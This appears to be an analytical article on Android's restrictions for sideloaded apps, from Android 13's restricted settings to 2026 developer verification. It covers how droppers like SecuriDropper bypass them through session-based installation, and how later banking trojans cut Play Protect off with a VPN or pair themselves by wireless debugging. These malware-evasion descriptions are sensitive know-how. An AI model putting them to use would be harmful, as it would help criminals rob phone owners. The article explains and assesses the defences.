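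An app that opens its own session can leave out the label, which Android Developers' *PackageInstaller.SessionParams* describes as optional and "informational". The default is unspecified, which doesn't trigger the block, so Android depends on the installing app to report that a file came from a risky source. Even a legitimate app might not do this. Rahman's example is Files by Google, a file manager that uses sessions although it isn't a store. Unless its developers added the label, someone could use it to install a downloaded APK without the restrictions.

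### From "deny" to "allow"

Android records the block in an app op called ACCESS_RESTRICTED_SETTINGS, whose value shows how far the user has got in lifting the block. The value "errored" is also called "deny". The table combines Rahman's description with the engineers' notes in e Foundation's copy of the code.

| Value | The app's accessibility service in Settings | "Allow restricted settings" in the app's menu | What moves it to the next value |
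|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Greyed out | Hidden | The user taps the service and sees a dialog |
| Ignore | Greyed out | Visible | The user picks the menu item and authenticates |
| Allow | Available as usual | Hidden | |

The default value for apps is "allow", but Android changes it to "deny" when installing an app with one of the two risky labels.

The dialog says that the setting is "currently unavailable" for the user's security. In the version Rahman tested, it didn't mention that the user could lift the block, or how. The menu item for lifting it is behind the three dots in the corner of the app's information page in Settings.

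Google's instructions and Kaspersky's *Restricted Settings in Android 13 and 14* both send people straight to this menu without mentioning that the user must first tap the greyed-out service. The code in e Foundation's copy shows the menu item only while the value is "ignore", so anyone who follows the instructions before seeing the dialog won't find it. This may have happened to a person on the GrapheneOS forum who reported in late 2022 that the menu no longer seemed to exist on a fresh installation of Android 13.

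Wai made two further changes that year. *Add OEM config for enhanced confirmation mode and add restricted read ops* stopped ordinary apps from reading the value, so that a malicious app couldn't find out that Android had restricted it. Honest apps can't read the value either, so they can't detect when to tell their users about the menu. The change also let phone makers turn the feature off, and *Apply enhanced confirmation mode OEM config to Settings* (Wai, 2022) made the Settings app apply that setting. A phone with Android 13 may therefore lack the block.

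### The same app from a browser and from a store

Suppose a developer offers a screen reader both on a website and in an app store, and someone downloads it from the website.

1. The user opens the file in the browser. If the browser has never installed an app before, the user first has to allow it to do so. This permission dates from Android 8, and the user grants it to each installing app separately, as the Android Developers Blog explained in 2017.
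2. The browser hands the file to the system's installer, and the user confirms the installation. The installer labels the app as a downloaded or local file, and Android sets the app op to "deny".
3. The user opens the accessibility page in Settings, finds the screen reader greyed out and taps it. The dialog appears, and the app op changes to "ignore".
4. The user opens the app's information page, taps the three dots, chooses "Allow restricted settings" and authenticates, for example with the phone's PIN. The app op changes to "allow".
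5. The user goes back to the accessibility page, turns on the service and accepts the usual warning about full control.

If the user gets the screen reader from the store instead, the store installs it in its own session. The app op stays at "allow", and the user can go directly to step 5, even if the two copies of the app are byte-for-byte identical.

The authentication in step 4 stops someone who has picked up an unlocked phone, but not a scammer who has talked the owner into lifting the block, because the owner knows the PIN. The scam does take longer, since the scammer now has to explain a dialog and a hidden menu as well as the accessibility switch.

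### The first two restricted capabilities

The version that Rahman first described blocked only accessibility services, though Rahman thought notification listeners might follow. Within months, the restriction covered them too. In July, a month before Android 13's release, Romero (2022) reported in *Android 13 Restricted setting feature blocks sideloaded apps from notifications* that Rahman had discovered the change. Without it, a trojan that couldn't read the screen could still have asked for notification access and read one-time codes in notifications.

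Kaspersky knew of no other restricted capabilities in Android 13 and 14. It had to work out the list from developer articles because Google hadn't made it easy to find. Sideloaded apps could still become device administrators and get permission to draw over other apps. Google restricted more capabilities in later versions.

### BugDrop

Any app that the user has allowed to install other apps, including a dropper, can open an installation session. When the victim sideloads the dropper, Android restricts its settings, but the dropper doesn't need accessibility access. It installs the actual trojan in a session that it opens itself, without a risky label, so Android treats the trojan as an app from a store.

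ThreatFabric had predicted this before Android 13 was out, and soon found someone trying it. ThreatFabric's *BugDrop* (2022) describes how its researchers, while investigating the banking trojan Xenomorph, found an openly accessible folder on a server. The folder contained an app that posed as a QR code reader. The app was a slightly modified version of Brox, malware that its makers had sold together with a course on writing malware. The new part was a reference to session-based installation. The name of this reference begins with "com.example.android", which suggests that the criminals had copied it from sample code.

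The dropper didn't work because its developers had forgotten to request the permission to install other apps. Android blocked the installation, and the dropper reported the error to the criminals' server. ThreatFabric named the dropper BugDrop for its many bugs. The group behind it, which called itself Hadoken Security, closed the folder a few hours later, after researchers had begun discussing it on Twitter.

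ThreatFabric published its findings on August 16, 2022. Google released Android 13 the same week, according to Vumetric's *Malware devs already bypassed Android 13's new security feature* (2022). That title is premature because BugDrop was still unfinished.

### SecuriDropper

For about a year after that, ThreatFabric didn't see criminals use the method on a large scale. Then it found SecuriDropper, which it calls the first widely distributed dropper to get around restricted settings. ThreatFabric's *Bypassing Android 13 Restrictions with SecuriDropper* (2023) describes the dropper as a service for other criminals, who supplied their own malware for it to install.

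The victim first installs what looks like an ordinary app. More than a quarter of the disguises were Google apps or Android updates and another quarter were video players, according to TechRepublic's *New SecuriDropper Malware Bypasses Android 13 Restrictions, Disguised as Legitimate Applications*. The rest included security apps (15%) and games. The app asks for access to the phone's storage and for permission to install and delete other apps. It then shows an error message with a button labeled "Reinstall".

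Pressing the button installs the malware in a session. By default, Android still asks the user to confirm an installation started by an ordinary app, but a victim who has just pressed "Reinstall" expects this prompt. The malware then asks for accessibility access, and the victim can turn it on in Settings as usual.

ThreatFabric found SecuriDropper installing SpyNote, a spying program that uses accessibility access to collect text messages, call logs and screen recordings, and Ermac, a banking trojan. Criminals spread SpyNote through fake websites and Ermac through the chat platform Discord. At about the same time, the sellers of Zombinder, an older service that attaches a dropper to a working copy of a legitimate app, began to advertise that it could also get around Android 13's restrictions. ThreatFabric noticed that their $1,000 package included a plain dropper much like SecuriDropper,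 but couldn't establish a connection between the two.

A victim could have lifted the block by hand, so ThreatFabric slightly overstates the case when it argues that SpyNote could not have obtained the access it needs without a dropper of this kind. But criminals who send out thousands of messages can't guide each victim through a hidden menu, and SecuriDropper made that unnecessary.

When The Hacker News (2023) asked Google about SecuriDropper, a spokesperson called restricted settings "an extra layer of protection" on top of the user's confirmation, and said Play Protect can warn about or block malicious apps. The spokesperson neither disputed that the bypass worked nor announced a fix.

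Android 14 didn't fix the problem either. Kaspersky describes the same mechanism and gap in Android 13 and 14, and NoypiGeeks reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked the method on Android 14 and found that it still worked.

### Gadgetbridge and F-Droid

Gadgetbridge connects a phone to smartwatches and fitness bands. It needs notification access to show messages on the watch, and many people install it from F-Droid, a store for free and open-source software. Google had told Rahman that restricted settings would not affect apps from stores, whether preinstalled or sideloaded, and Rahman gives F-Droid as an example of a sideloaded store. But F-Droid still used the older installation method, so Android 13 treated all its apps as if users had installed them from files outside a store.

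One user documented the problem in F-Droid's *Installed apps cannot access notifications and Accessibility APIs on Android 13+*. Notification access for Gadgetbridge was greyed out. A version of Gadgetbridge for the Bangle.js watch was available from both F-Droid and Google Play, but only the Google Play copy could get notification access. The user lifted the block with a command from a computer and asked whether F-Droid could switch to session-based installation.

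In the GrapheneOS forum thread *Cannot add Gadgetbridge to "Device & app notifications"*, Nobodi asked for help because their new watch couldn't show notifications. Someone explained the hidden menu, which solved the problem. Another person recommended Droid-ify, an alternative to F-Droid's own app that already used the newer method.

A watch's companion app can also request notification access through a separate Android interface, but the block still applies. If the app was sideloaded, the user must allow restricted settings before it makes the request, according to the documentation in e Foundation's copy of Android.

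The problem also affected proprietary software. Dignited's *How to fix Huawei Health Notification ‘Restricted Setting’ on Android 13* describes a Huawei fitness band that stopped showing notifications and calls after the user's phone was updated to Android 13. The user noticed a few days after the update, and restarted the band's app, cleared its data and logged in again before discovering the cause.

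F-Droid eventually made a session installer the default in version 1.19. F-Droid's *Create app shortcuts on home screen after install* shows that a test version of 1.19 already had one. Chipp.in reports that the new version could also update apps automatically on Android 12 and later, and that users could turn the old installer back on in the expert settings. F-Droid's *One nineteen suggested to all* (2024) recommended the version to all users on February 22, 2024, eighteen months after Android 13's release. By then, SecuriDropper had been using session-based installation for at least three months.

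### Did the block favour Google Play?

Restricted settings can look like a way of steering people towards Google's own store. They never block an app installed from Google Play, but people who install the same app from the developer's website see a dialog that suggests it is dangerous. The Bangle.js comparison looks like a clear example, because the copy from Google Play worked and the copy from a competing store didn't.

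The exemption for other stores weakens this criticism a good deal. Any store could avoid the block without registering with Google or passing a review, by using an interface open to all developers. Droid-ify did so from the beginning. F-Droid had trouble because of its old installer, and it fixed the problem without Google's help. Stores could also label their apps as coming from a store. In *Set session installer package source to STORE type*, a developer proposed this for an unofficial store client, citing an article about the new restriction as the reason.

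The criticism is stronger for developers who don't distribute through a store. Someone who publishes an accessibility tool on a website can't remove the block, and has to explain to users, some of them blind or with limited movement, how to find a hidden menu. Google could correctly reply that malware also arrives through website downloads, but the block makes setup harder for people who may need the app to operate their phone.

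Google's openness to other stores also created the gap that SecuriDropper used. Google can't know every store in advance, so Android 13 accepted any installer that behaved like a store, which a dropper can also do. Exempting only stores on an approved list would have stopped SecuriDropper, but Google would then have had to decide which of its competitors count as stores, and the accusation of favouritism would have been much harder to answer. Google did later add an allowlist to restricted settings.

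### Did it reduce infections?

Google doesn't seem to have published any figures on this. The best evidence would be a comparison of how often the same trojans obtained accessibility access on Android 12 and Android 13 phones. Google could probably approximate this with Play Protect data, though it would have to allow for differences between owners of newer and older phones.

The security companies don't offer measurements either. ThreatFabric lists two samples of SecuriDropper and two of the malware it installed, but gives no infection count. Kaspersky, which sells antivirus software, concludes that restricted settings works "not very well" and stops only old malware, and recommends that readers scan their apps with a good antivirus.

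Kaspersky's distinction between old and new malware is also less clear than it sounds, because criminals could get an old trojan past the block without changing it. They only had to deliver it with a newer dropper, which they could rent. Otherwise, a block that stopped only old trojans could still have protected a lot of people, since criminals had been reusing leaked ones for years.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the block hindered criminals. Hadoken Security tried to get around it before Android 13 was released, and by late 2023 the sellers of Zombinder were advertising a bypass. They probably wouldn't have bothered if many victims had been lifting the block themselves. It is unclear whether the block protected people during the year or so between BugDrop and SecuriDropper, or whether too few potential victims had Android 13 for most criminals to see a reason to change their methods.

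Criminals had used droppers before Android 13 and had other reasons to use them, so the popularity of droppers doesn't settle the question. ThaiCERT's *Android Droppers Evolve Beyond Banking Trojans to Spread SMS Stealers and Spyware* (2025) cites ThreatFabric's observation that criminals had begun using droppers even for simple programs that steal text messages. Reading text messages requires only a runtime permission, which Android 13's restricted settings didn't cover.

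## 2024 to 2026: wider restrictions in Android 15, 16 and 17

In Android 15, released in 2024, Google extended restricted settings to text message access and most of the other capabilities that Android 13 had left open. But restricted settings depended entirely on how an app was installed, which droppers could fake. Google therefore also began to check other factors, such as an app's stated purpose, its developer's identity, and whether the user is on a call with a stranger.

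### Hiding fields and one-time codes

The first of these measures came earlier, in Android 14 (2023), and protected the apps that trojans attack. Before then, a bank could hide its password field from accessibility services only by hiding it from all of them, including TalkBack, which locked out blind customers. Android 14 let developers mark a field or button with a property called accessibilityDataSensitive. Only services declared as accessibility tools, through the isAccessibilityTool setting from 2021, can find a marked item in the accessibility tree or press it. Android also applies the property automatically to buttons that reject touches through an overlay, so some apps got the protection without new code.

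A script like Gustuff's can't press a "Send" button that its accessibility service can't find. Unlike a similar 2017 proposal by Fratantonio and colleagues, Google's version also gives access to screen readers other than TalkBack. But a trojan's developer can falsely set isAccessibilityTool to true, and Google Play's reviewers or Play Protect then have to detect it.

In Android 15, most notification listeners receive a notice in place of the text when Android recognises a one-time code in a notification. Listeners had been able to read these codes since 2013. Google exempted a few kinds of app, such as companion apps for watches, because people expect to read their messages on the watch. It didn't exempt apps that copy notifications to a computer, so people who want their codes there have to restore the access with a command.

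An app with permission to read text messages could get the codes without the notification. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), Android now also hides codes in text messages from most apps for three hours, by which time most of them have expired. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility rules for Android 17 also prohibit phones from recording or casting windows that contain one-time passwords.

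An accessibility service can presumably still read a code off the screen when the owner opens the message, unless the messaging app marks the text as sensitive.

### The Android 15 list

Google's compatibility document specifies what Android 15 phones must restrict for sideloaded apps. The table is based on the summary in Android Authority's *Android 15 cracks down on sideloaded apps even harder to protect users* (2024).

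| Kind of access | Restricted for sideloaded apps |
|---|---|
| Special app access | Accessibility services and notification listeners (both since Android 13), device administration, drawing over other apps, usage access |
| Default-app roles | Phone app, text messaging app |
| Runtime permissions | Text messages |

Usage access lets an app see which apps the user opens and how often, which gives a trojan another way to tell when to show a fake login page. The roles are on the list because the default messaging app can read text messages anyway. If Google had restricted only the permission, a trojan could have asked to become the default messaging app instead, as Svpeng did in 2017.

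Unlike the other items on the list, access to text messages normally takes a single tap in a dialog. For a sideloaded app, the user must now lift the block first, as for an accessibility service.

Google also gave phone makers less choice. On Android 13 they could turn restricted settings off, but phones with Android 15 must have them on by default. Google only "strongly recommends" that makers not offer a switch that turns the feature off for all apps. Makers must let users lift the block for a single app on that app's information page.

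None of this affected droppers. A trojan that a dropper installed in its own session still escaped all eight restrictions at once.

### Enhanced Confirmation Mode

Google had been preparing a fix for this. Android Authority's *Android 15 may make it even harder for sideloaded apps* (2024) describes Enhanced Confirmation Mode, found in a test version that April. This mode checks which app did the installing instead of relying on the installation method.

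The phone's system software includes a list of trusted packages and installers. Each entry gives an app's name and a fingerprint of its developer's signing certificate. Both must match, so a dropper can't pass as a trusted installer by using the name of a well-known store.

The rules appear in a comment in the file that holds the list, in e Foundation's copy of Android. If the list names at least one trusted installer, an app is exempt from the restrictions only if the app itself is listed, or if a listed or preinstalled installer installed it without a risky label. SecuriDropper is neither listed nor preinstalled, so Android would then restrict any trojan it installed, even one without a risky label.

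If the list includes no installers, Android restricts only apps that have a risky label, aren't preinstalled and aren't on the list themselves. This rule is practically the same as Android 13's and leaves the same gap.

Google deployed the mode, but apparently not the allowlist that was supposed to make it stricter. Android Authority thought in September 2024 that Google hadn't deployed any of it yet, but the mode's code has been in use since 2025 because Android 16's restrictions during phone calls build on it. The allowlist was empty in the test version that Android Authority examined, and it is also empty in e Foundation's copy. A phone maker could fill in its own list without announcing it, so some phones may be stricter. But on the public evidence, restricted settings still don't stop a trojan installed with SecuriDropper's method.

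Google may have hesitated because a list would affect other stores. Preinstalled stores, such as Samsung's on a Samsung phone, would pass automatically, but F-Droid, which people download themselves, would need Google or the phone maker to list it. A list also wouldn't close the gap completely, because a preinstalled file manager that left out the label would still count as a trustworthy source.

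### Blocks during phone calls

Phone scammers often get people to weaken their security settings or give an app more access, according to *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025). The caller may claim to be from the victim's bank, say that their savings are in danger, and then tell them which buttons to press to sideload an app and change the settings.

Android 16 (2025) blocks two of these steps during a call: turning on an accessibility service and giving a browser or messaging app permission to install other apps. A third block prevents the user from turning off Play Protect, and also works on older phones, back to Android 6. Google tested this block in Singapore in 2024, according to Android Authority's *These new Android tools could stop scammers from robbing your loved ones* (2025).

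The sources differ on which calls trigger the block. Android Authority's *Android 16 will fight scammers by blocking certain features during phone calls* (2025) is based on a test version from February 2025, whose on-screen message referred only to "a phone call", as if the block covered all calls. When Google announced the feature in May, its head of Android security, Kleidermacher, wrote that it applied only to calls with people who aren't in the user's contacts. Google's account should be taken as correct because it is later and comes from the company that built the feature. The message in the test version just omits the condition. People can therefore still help their grandparents set up a screen reader over the phone if the grandparents have saved their number.

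A scammer who fakes the number of a bank that the victim has saved would presumably fall under the exception for contacts. In 2026 Google announced a separate measure against faked bank numbers. When a call seems to come from a participating bank, Android checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling, and ends the call if it isn't. The first participants were Revolut, Itaú and Nubank.

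Most of Android's earlier warnings described what an accessibility service can do, on the assumption that people who understood this would turn down a suspicious app. That doesn't help much when someone the victim trusts is explaining the warning away as it appears. The victim may understand that the app will control the phone, and believe that this is how the bank will rescue the money. A clearer warning wouldn't change that belief, but ending the call with the scammer might. This is also why the block covers accessibility services from any app, including apps from Google Play.

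A scammer can still tell the victim to hang up, turn on the switch and wait for another call. Android Authority expects the extra step to make some people suspicious, particularly since they have just read that scammers often ask for this. That seems plausible, but there are no figures on how often it happens.

The block also comes too late when an app already has the access it needs. Accessibility services that are already on keep working during a call. Blind users need this, but it means a trojan's service keeps working too. If the victim's browser already has permission to install apps, it keeps that permission during the call.

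Some scammers ask victims to share their screen during a call, so they don't need an app of their own. When the call ends, Android now prompts people to stop sharing. In a trial with the British banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut, it also warned customers who opened their bank's app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller, and offered a button to end both the call and the sharing.

### Advanced Protection

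In Android 16, Google introduced Advanced Protection, an optional mode for people who are likely to be attacked, such as journalists and elected officials, and for anyone else who wants stronger security. A single switch turns on a group of protections. One of them, Intrusion Logging, keeps records that investigators can examine if they suspect that someone has broken into the phone. Google developed it with Amnesty International, Reporters Without Borders and others.

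With Android 17 (2026), the mode also denies accessibility access to every app that isn't declared as an accessibility tool. Android revokes any access such an app already has, and the user can't grant it again while the mode is on. This addresses a weakness in restricted settings, which still let an app from a store ask for full control of the phone whatever its purpose.

*Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes how Android Authority first noticed the change in an early test build and then tested it in a later one. On a Pixel 9a running the later build, dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in a floating pop-up, couldn't get the access it needs. The app still worked on a Pixel 10 Pro running Android 16 with Advanced Protection on. Google later announced the block as one of Android 17's additions to Advanced Protection, so it almost certainly reached the stable release.

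This hurts users of apps that Google doesn't count as accessibility tools, such as automation tools and launchers. They can't make an exception for one app, so to use dynamicSpot they have to turn off Advanced Protection and lose its other protections. That may be reasonable for someone who likes floating pop-ups, but it is much harder to accept for a journalist with a motor impairment who relies on an automation tool. AI assistants that operate the screen through an accessibility service also lose their access.

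The block alone would be easy to evade because it relies on what developers declare about their own apps, and a developer could falsely declare a trojan to be a screen reader. But Advanced Protection also prevents the user from allowing apps to install other apps, so such a trojan would usually have to pass a store's review first.

The mode does little for people like FluBot's victims, who are unlikely to have turned it on. Google planned to let companies turn it on for employees' phones later in 2026, which would reach some people who wouldn't have chosen it themselves.

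### Monitoring what apps do

Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that assistive apps and malware differ less in the access they request than in how they use it. Google's newer measures are meant to detect such differences while the app is running.

Live Threat Detection, part of Play Protect, uses AI on the phone to analyse how apps behave and warns the user about suspicious ones. In 2025 Google updated it to detect apps that hide or change their icon, as several banking trojans had done. The update was for the Pixel 6 and later Pixel phones, and for some new phones from other makers.

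In 2026 Google also added warnings about apps that forward text messages to another number. It added others about apps that use accessibility access to keep something on the screen that the user can't perceive, which could trick the user into an unintended tap. Android 12's opacity rule never covered this.

Google also announced dynamic signal monitoring, which is due on Android 17 in the second half of 2026. It checks how apps interact with the system against known suspicious patterns, such as an app hiding its icon and then launching from the background, or abusing accessibility access. Google can send new rules to phones when criminals change their methods, without waiting for the next version of Android. Bayton's *Reviewing the 2026 security paper* (2026) compares three editions of Google's Android security paper and describes a general shift from looking for malware towards monitoring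 behaviour and interrupting scams.

Behaviour is harder to fake than a label because a trojan must eventually do something harmful. But a monitor can react only after the suspicious behaviour has begun, and by then an automated transfer may already have gone through. According to Google, these features warn users and let them decide what to do. A trojan that controls the screen might be able to dismiss the warning or turn off Play Protect, as Cerberus and FluBot did, unless Google has blocked this too. Google gives no figures for how many trojans the monitoring catches or how often it wrongly flags a legitimate automation tool.

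### Developer verification

In August 2025 Google announced that it would also verify the identity of app developers. Developers have to give Google their legal name, address, email address and phone number, and may have to upload an official identity document, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Google to require identity verification for all Android app developers*. They also have to register their apps. Google Play already checked developers' identities, so the change matters most to those who distribute their apps elsewhere.

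A banned developer can come back under another name. Mishaal Rahman, who had written about restricted settings before joining Google, said in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Google Tightens Android Sideloading* (2026) that verification should make it much harder for a criminal to spread another harmful app quickly after Google takes down the first. Verification doesn't prove that an app is safe, and a criminal may still register with someone else's identity.

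The rules took effect on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. They apply to Google-certified devices running Android 7 or later. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) lists the seven participating stores: Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion. Starting with these stores is slightly surprising, since a trojan that arrives by text message doesn't come from any of them.

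The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with the same seven stores. Simons (2026) reports in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that Google will then extend the rules to all other sources of apps over several months. The rules will not cover the kind of website that FluBot used until this extension. They should then also hinder droppers, because both the dropper and the trojan it installs will have to be registered apps.

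### The 24-hour wait

People can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow, which it began to roll out in August 2026. Forsythe (2026) explains the reasoning behind it in *Android developer verification*, and TechRepublic gives some of the details.

1. The user taps the phone's build number seven times to reveal the developer options, turns on the setting for apps from unverified developers and confirms the screen lock.
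2. The user confirms that nobody is pressuring them to do this.
3. The phone restarts, which cuts off any phone call or remote-control session.
4. The user waits 24 hours.
5. The user returns to the setting, authenticates again and allows such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

After this, Android still shows a warning for each unregistered app, but the user can tap "Install anyway". Installing apps from a computer with the developers' command-line tool avoids both the identity check and the wait. If the setting is off, unregistered apps already on the phone can't receive updates either, so the seven-day option is inconvenient for anyone who wants to keep such an app.

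The wait is aimed at the same kind of coercion as the blocks during calls, and it deals with their main weakness, which is that a scammer can get around them by calling back a minute later. A day probably gives the victim time to calm down, talk to a relative or ring the real bank. The wait is likely to do less against a scammer who has spent weeks gaining someone's trust and can easily wait another day.

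To show how serious the problem is, Forsythe cites an industry survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, and an estimate of $442 billion in losses worldwide. These figures cover scams of every kind, so they don't measure losses from sideloaded apps or how much of those losses a waiting period might prevent.

### The objections of independent developers

F-Droid objected soon after the announcement. It said it couldn't force the volunteers who write its apps to register with Google, and couldn't register the apps itself without taking over identifiers that belong to their developers. It feared the rules would end the store as it existed. Other objectors write software under a pseudonym and don't want to give a company their legal name, or belong to communities that modify existing apps. TechRepublic points out that Google gains more control over how easily people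 can get software from outside the usual stores.

Many users didn't like the advanced flow either. In a reader poll by Android Authority, reported by Keverenge, 82% called it overkill or thought that it made Android less open. (Readers of a site for Android enthusiasts are more likely than most people to sideload apps, so the wider public may well care less.)

Google responded mainly by adding exceptions. Forsythe presents the advanced flow as an option for experienced users who want to take an informed risk. Students and hobbyists can open a free account without an identity document and share their apps with a limited number of devices. Google raised this limit from 20 to 50, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google says other developers can register an app in less than ten minutes, and it has published a guide for apps in open-source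 collections. It also points out that registered apps already make up over 99% of installations worldwide.

That last figure doesn't answer the objection very well. A few hugely popular apps account for a large share of installations, so the figure could be over 99% even if most small developers had refused to register. Pogorelec remarks that the rest is a small number "unless the app is yours". Fifty devices are enough for a school project, but not for someone who offers a free screen reader on a website. That developer can register, which takes little time but means giving up some privacy, or ask every new user to wait a day. Registering doesn't exempt the app from restricted settings.

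The advanced flow is a better answer because it keeps Google's refusal to register a developer from amounting to a ban. But F-Droid objected to developers having to register with Google at all, and an exception for users willing to wait doesn't remove that requirement.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it checks | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Fields hidden from accessibility services (Android 14) | Declared purpose | The developer of the app that contains the field |
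| One-time codes hidden from notification listeners (Android 15) | Content of the notification and kind of listener | The user, with a command from a computer |
| Restricted settings, longer list (Android 15) | Origin, by label | The user, for one app at a time |
| Enhanced Confirmation Mode's allowlist (apparently unused) | Origin, by installer | The phone maker, by adding an entry; the user, for one app at a time |
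| Blocks during calls with non-contacts (Android 16) | Moment | Nobody during the call; the user can hang up |
| Advanced Protection's accessibility block (Android 17) | Declared purpose | The user, by turning off the whole mode |
| Live Threat Detection and dynamic signal monitoring | Behaviour | The user, by ignoring the warning |
| Developer verification (four countries in 2026) | Identity | The user, after 24 hours or from a computer |

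## 2023 to 2026: banking trojans after the restrictions

Banking trojans survived Google's restrictions. *Mobile Banking Heist* (2026), a report by the mobile security company Zimperium, counts 34 active malware families in 2025. The trojans that researchers described in 2026 still request accessibility access soon after they reach a phone. Their developers have mostly changed how the malware gets onto the phone and what it does once it has that access.

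### What accessibility malware did in 2022

The largest analysis covers malware from just before the restrictions could have had much effect. *DVa* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,850 samples from August to December 2022, the first months of Android 13. All of them declared an accessibility service, and at least five antivirus programs had flagged each one.

Such malware is hard to study because it does little on an empty test phone. It looks for particular banking apps and often downloads the code for attacking a bank only after finding that bank's app. The researchers therefore built DVa, a program that makes about 37,000 popular apps appear to be installed. DVa also sends the malware the accessibility event that each app would cause when opened. If the malware reacts, DVa records which app triggered the reaction and traces the paths through the malware's code to work out what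 they do, such as reading a one-time code or pressing a transfer button. In 20 samples that the researchers had also analyzed by hand, DVa found 206 of the 220 targeted apps.

DVa also found that the Cerberus trojan could download code to send money automatically from 12 further apps, including the Chime banking app. Analysts had studied Cerberus for years and knew about its fake login pages, but not this capability.

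DVa found targets for 4,291 of the samples. Many samples attacked several kinds of app.

| Kind of app | Apps targeted | Samples that targeted them |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 159 | 3,579 |
| Cryptocurrency | 16 | 1,130 |
| Shopping | 13 | 257 |
| Social media | 11 | 539 |
| Transport | 6 | 45 |
| Authentication | 5 | 3,022 |
| Communication | 5 | 1,374 |

Most of the other samples could no longer reach their servers. Some weren't banking trojans; six of the ten that the researchers checked by hand were utilities such as file managers. The figures also count samples rather than infected phones, so a trojan that criminals repackaged a hundred times counts for more than one that robbed more people but was repackaged less often.

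About 92% of all the samples stopped the user from turning off their accessibility service, and 89% interfered with Play Protect. Only 2% made themselves device administrators, although device administration had been the main tool of phone ransomware in 2015. Xu and colleagues think developers were avoiding it by 2022 because antivirus programs treat it as a strong sign of malware.

The researchers also ran 14 of the samples on Android 13. Four failed to install, and Play Protect blocked eight of the other ten until the researchers added a trivial file to each and re-signed it. Everything those ten samples had done on Android 9 then still worked. The test started with accessibility access already granted, so it didn't measure the effect of restricted settings, but it shows that Android 13 did little to restrain a trojan that had this access.

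On other phones, Xu and colleagues added their own version of a defence that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2021, which limits where an accessibility service can send what it reads. It stopped all screen recording, but 17 of the 28 malicious behaviours that remained on Android 13 still worked, partly because some trojans tapped fixed positions without reading the screen first. Huang and colleagues had foreseen this weakness.

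Some defences also work only if app developers adopt them. Of 11 leading authentication apps that Xu and colleagues tried on Android 14, only 2FAS and Dashlane used the system's new property for sensitive fields to hide their codes.

### Getting the malware installed

In April 2026, more than three and a half years after BugDrop, Zimperium (2026) found that the droppers for the banking trojans it was studying all used session-based installation to get past the restrictions on sideloaded apps. One of the trojans, SaferRat, came in a dropper that imitated a Google Play update. The same month, CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer emergency team, analysed another two-stage trojan, whose second app used the name "Google Play Services". The lasting effect of Android 13's block on criminals therefore seems to be that they need a dropper, which many of them were already using.

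Criminals have also started to imitate Android's own settings. Oblivion RAT, a remote-control trojan that criminals can rent, shows close copies of Google Play's update page and Android's accessibility settings, according to Zimperium's *Extended Rapid Response* (2026). The copies can't grant access, so the victim still has to turn on the real switch, but they let criminals write text that appears to come from Android. Google's system-drawn pages were supposed to prevent this.

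A newer step is to cut Play Protect off from the internet. Android lets a VPN app carry the phone's internet traffic once the user has accepted a connection request. The dropper for RemControl, a trojan that Group-IB described in September 2026, sends Play Protect's traffic into a VPN that doesn't forward it. Group-IB calls this a recurring pattern. Google's block on switching off Play Protect during phone calls doesn't help, because the user never has to switch it off. *RemControl Banking Trojan Gives Attackers Remote Control of Android* (Coker, 2026) reports that the dropper also signs the trojan with a fresh key on each phone, so scanners can't match it to a known file.

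It is unclear how much protection this removes, because Play Protect can also scan apps offline. But criminals have good reason to try. Play Protect has a feature that blocks sideloaded apps if they request permissions that fraudsters commonly abuse, and Google extended it to all Android users in Malaysia in April 2026.

### The fake drama app in Taiwan

On November 26, 2026, Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau announced that it had found a trojan on the phones of some people whose bank accounts had been emptied, according to *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026), by the anoni.net community. Between September and November 21, the police received more than 100 reports of unexplained transfers, with losses of over NT$17.42 million (roughly half a million US dollars). The thefts affected customers of 18 banks, one securities firm and three electronic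 payment companies, according to 東森美洲電視's *快刪這類App！18家銀行帳戶1742萬遭盜轉 原因找到了* (2026).

The victims had downloaded an app for watching short dramas from a website or an advertising link. It showed a fake Google Play update and asked to set up a VPN, which the police say was meant to block the phone's security checks. Then it installed a second app without an icon. Screens explaining how to turn on accessibility access kept appearing. Once the victim followed them, the trojan covered the screen and, within tens of seconds, gave itself 12 kinds of authorization, including text messages, the camera, the microphone and device administration, as 張 (2026) reports in *裝「假黃果短劇App」中招！上百人網銀遭盜轉千萬*.

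Some people said the transfers had happened late at night and that they had received no one-time codes. The trojan could delete text messages, but the police didn't say that this was the reason. They asked victims not to reset their phones, because a reset destroys evidence. (The Irish police had recommended exactly that to FluBot's victims in 2022.)

The total probably includes other kinds of theft. The police found the trojan on only some of the phones they examined, and in other cases someone had logged in to the account from an unknown device. Without the victims' Android versions, it is also impossible to tell which of Google's restrictions applied to the trojan.

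The Taiwanese case and the others from 2026 show that criminals can still trick people into turning on the switch. They don't show how many thefts the restrictions prevented, because police and security companies mostly study phones on which the malware worked. People who gave up and deleted the app because the switch was greyed out had no theft to report.

### Wireless debugging

Some trojans now use accessibility access to gain a power that none of the special app access settings control. Developers use a tool called Android Debug Bridge to operate phones from a computer, and wireless debugging lets them do so without a cable. To connect a computer, the developer enters a six-digit code that the phone displays. The code protects the phone only if nobody but the owner can see the screen.

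Arntz's *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (2026) reports that RatHat, a trojan Zimperium described in September 2026, taps through the developer options, turns on wireless debugging, reads the pairing code off the screen and pairs the phone with itself. ThaiCERT's *RedHook Android Malware Uses Wireless ADB to Control Infected Devices* describes the same method in another trojan. The developers of ToxicPanda 2.0, which Zimperium announced in August, were also trying to automate it, but IntelFusions' *Android trojan runs the fraud from your own phone* (2026) warns against treating that attempt as a finished capability.

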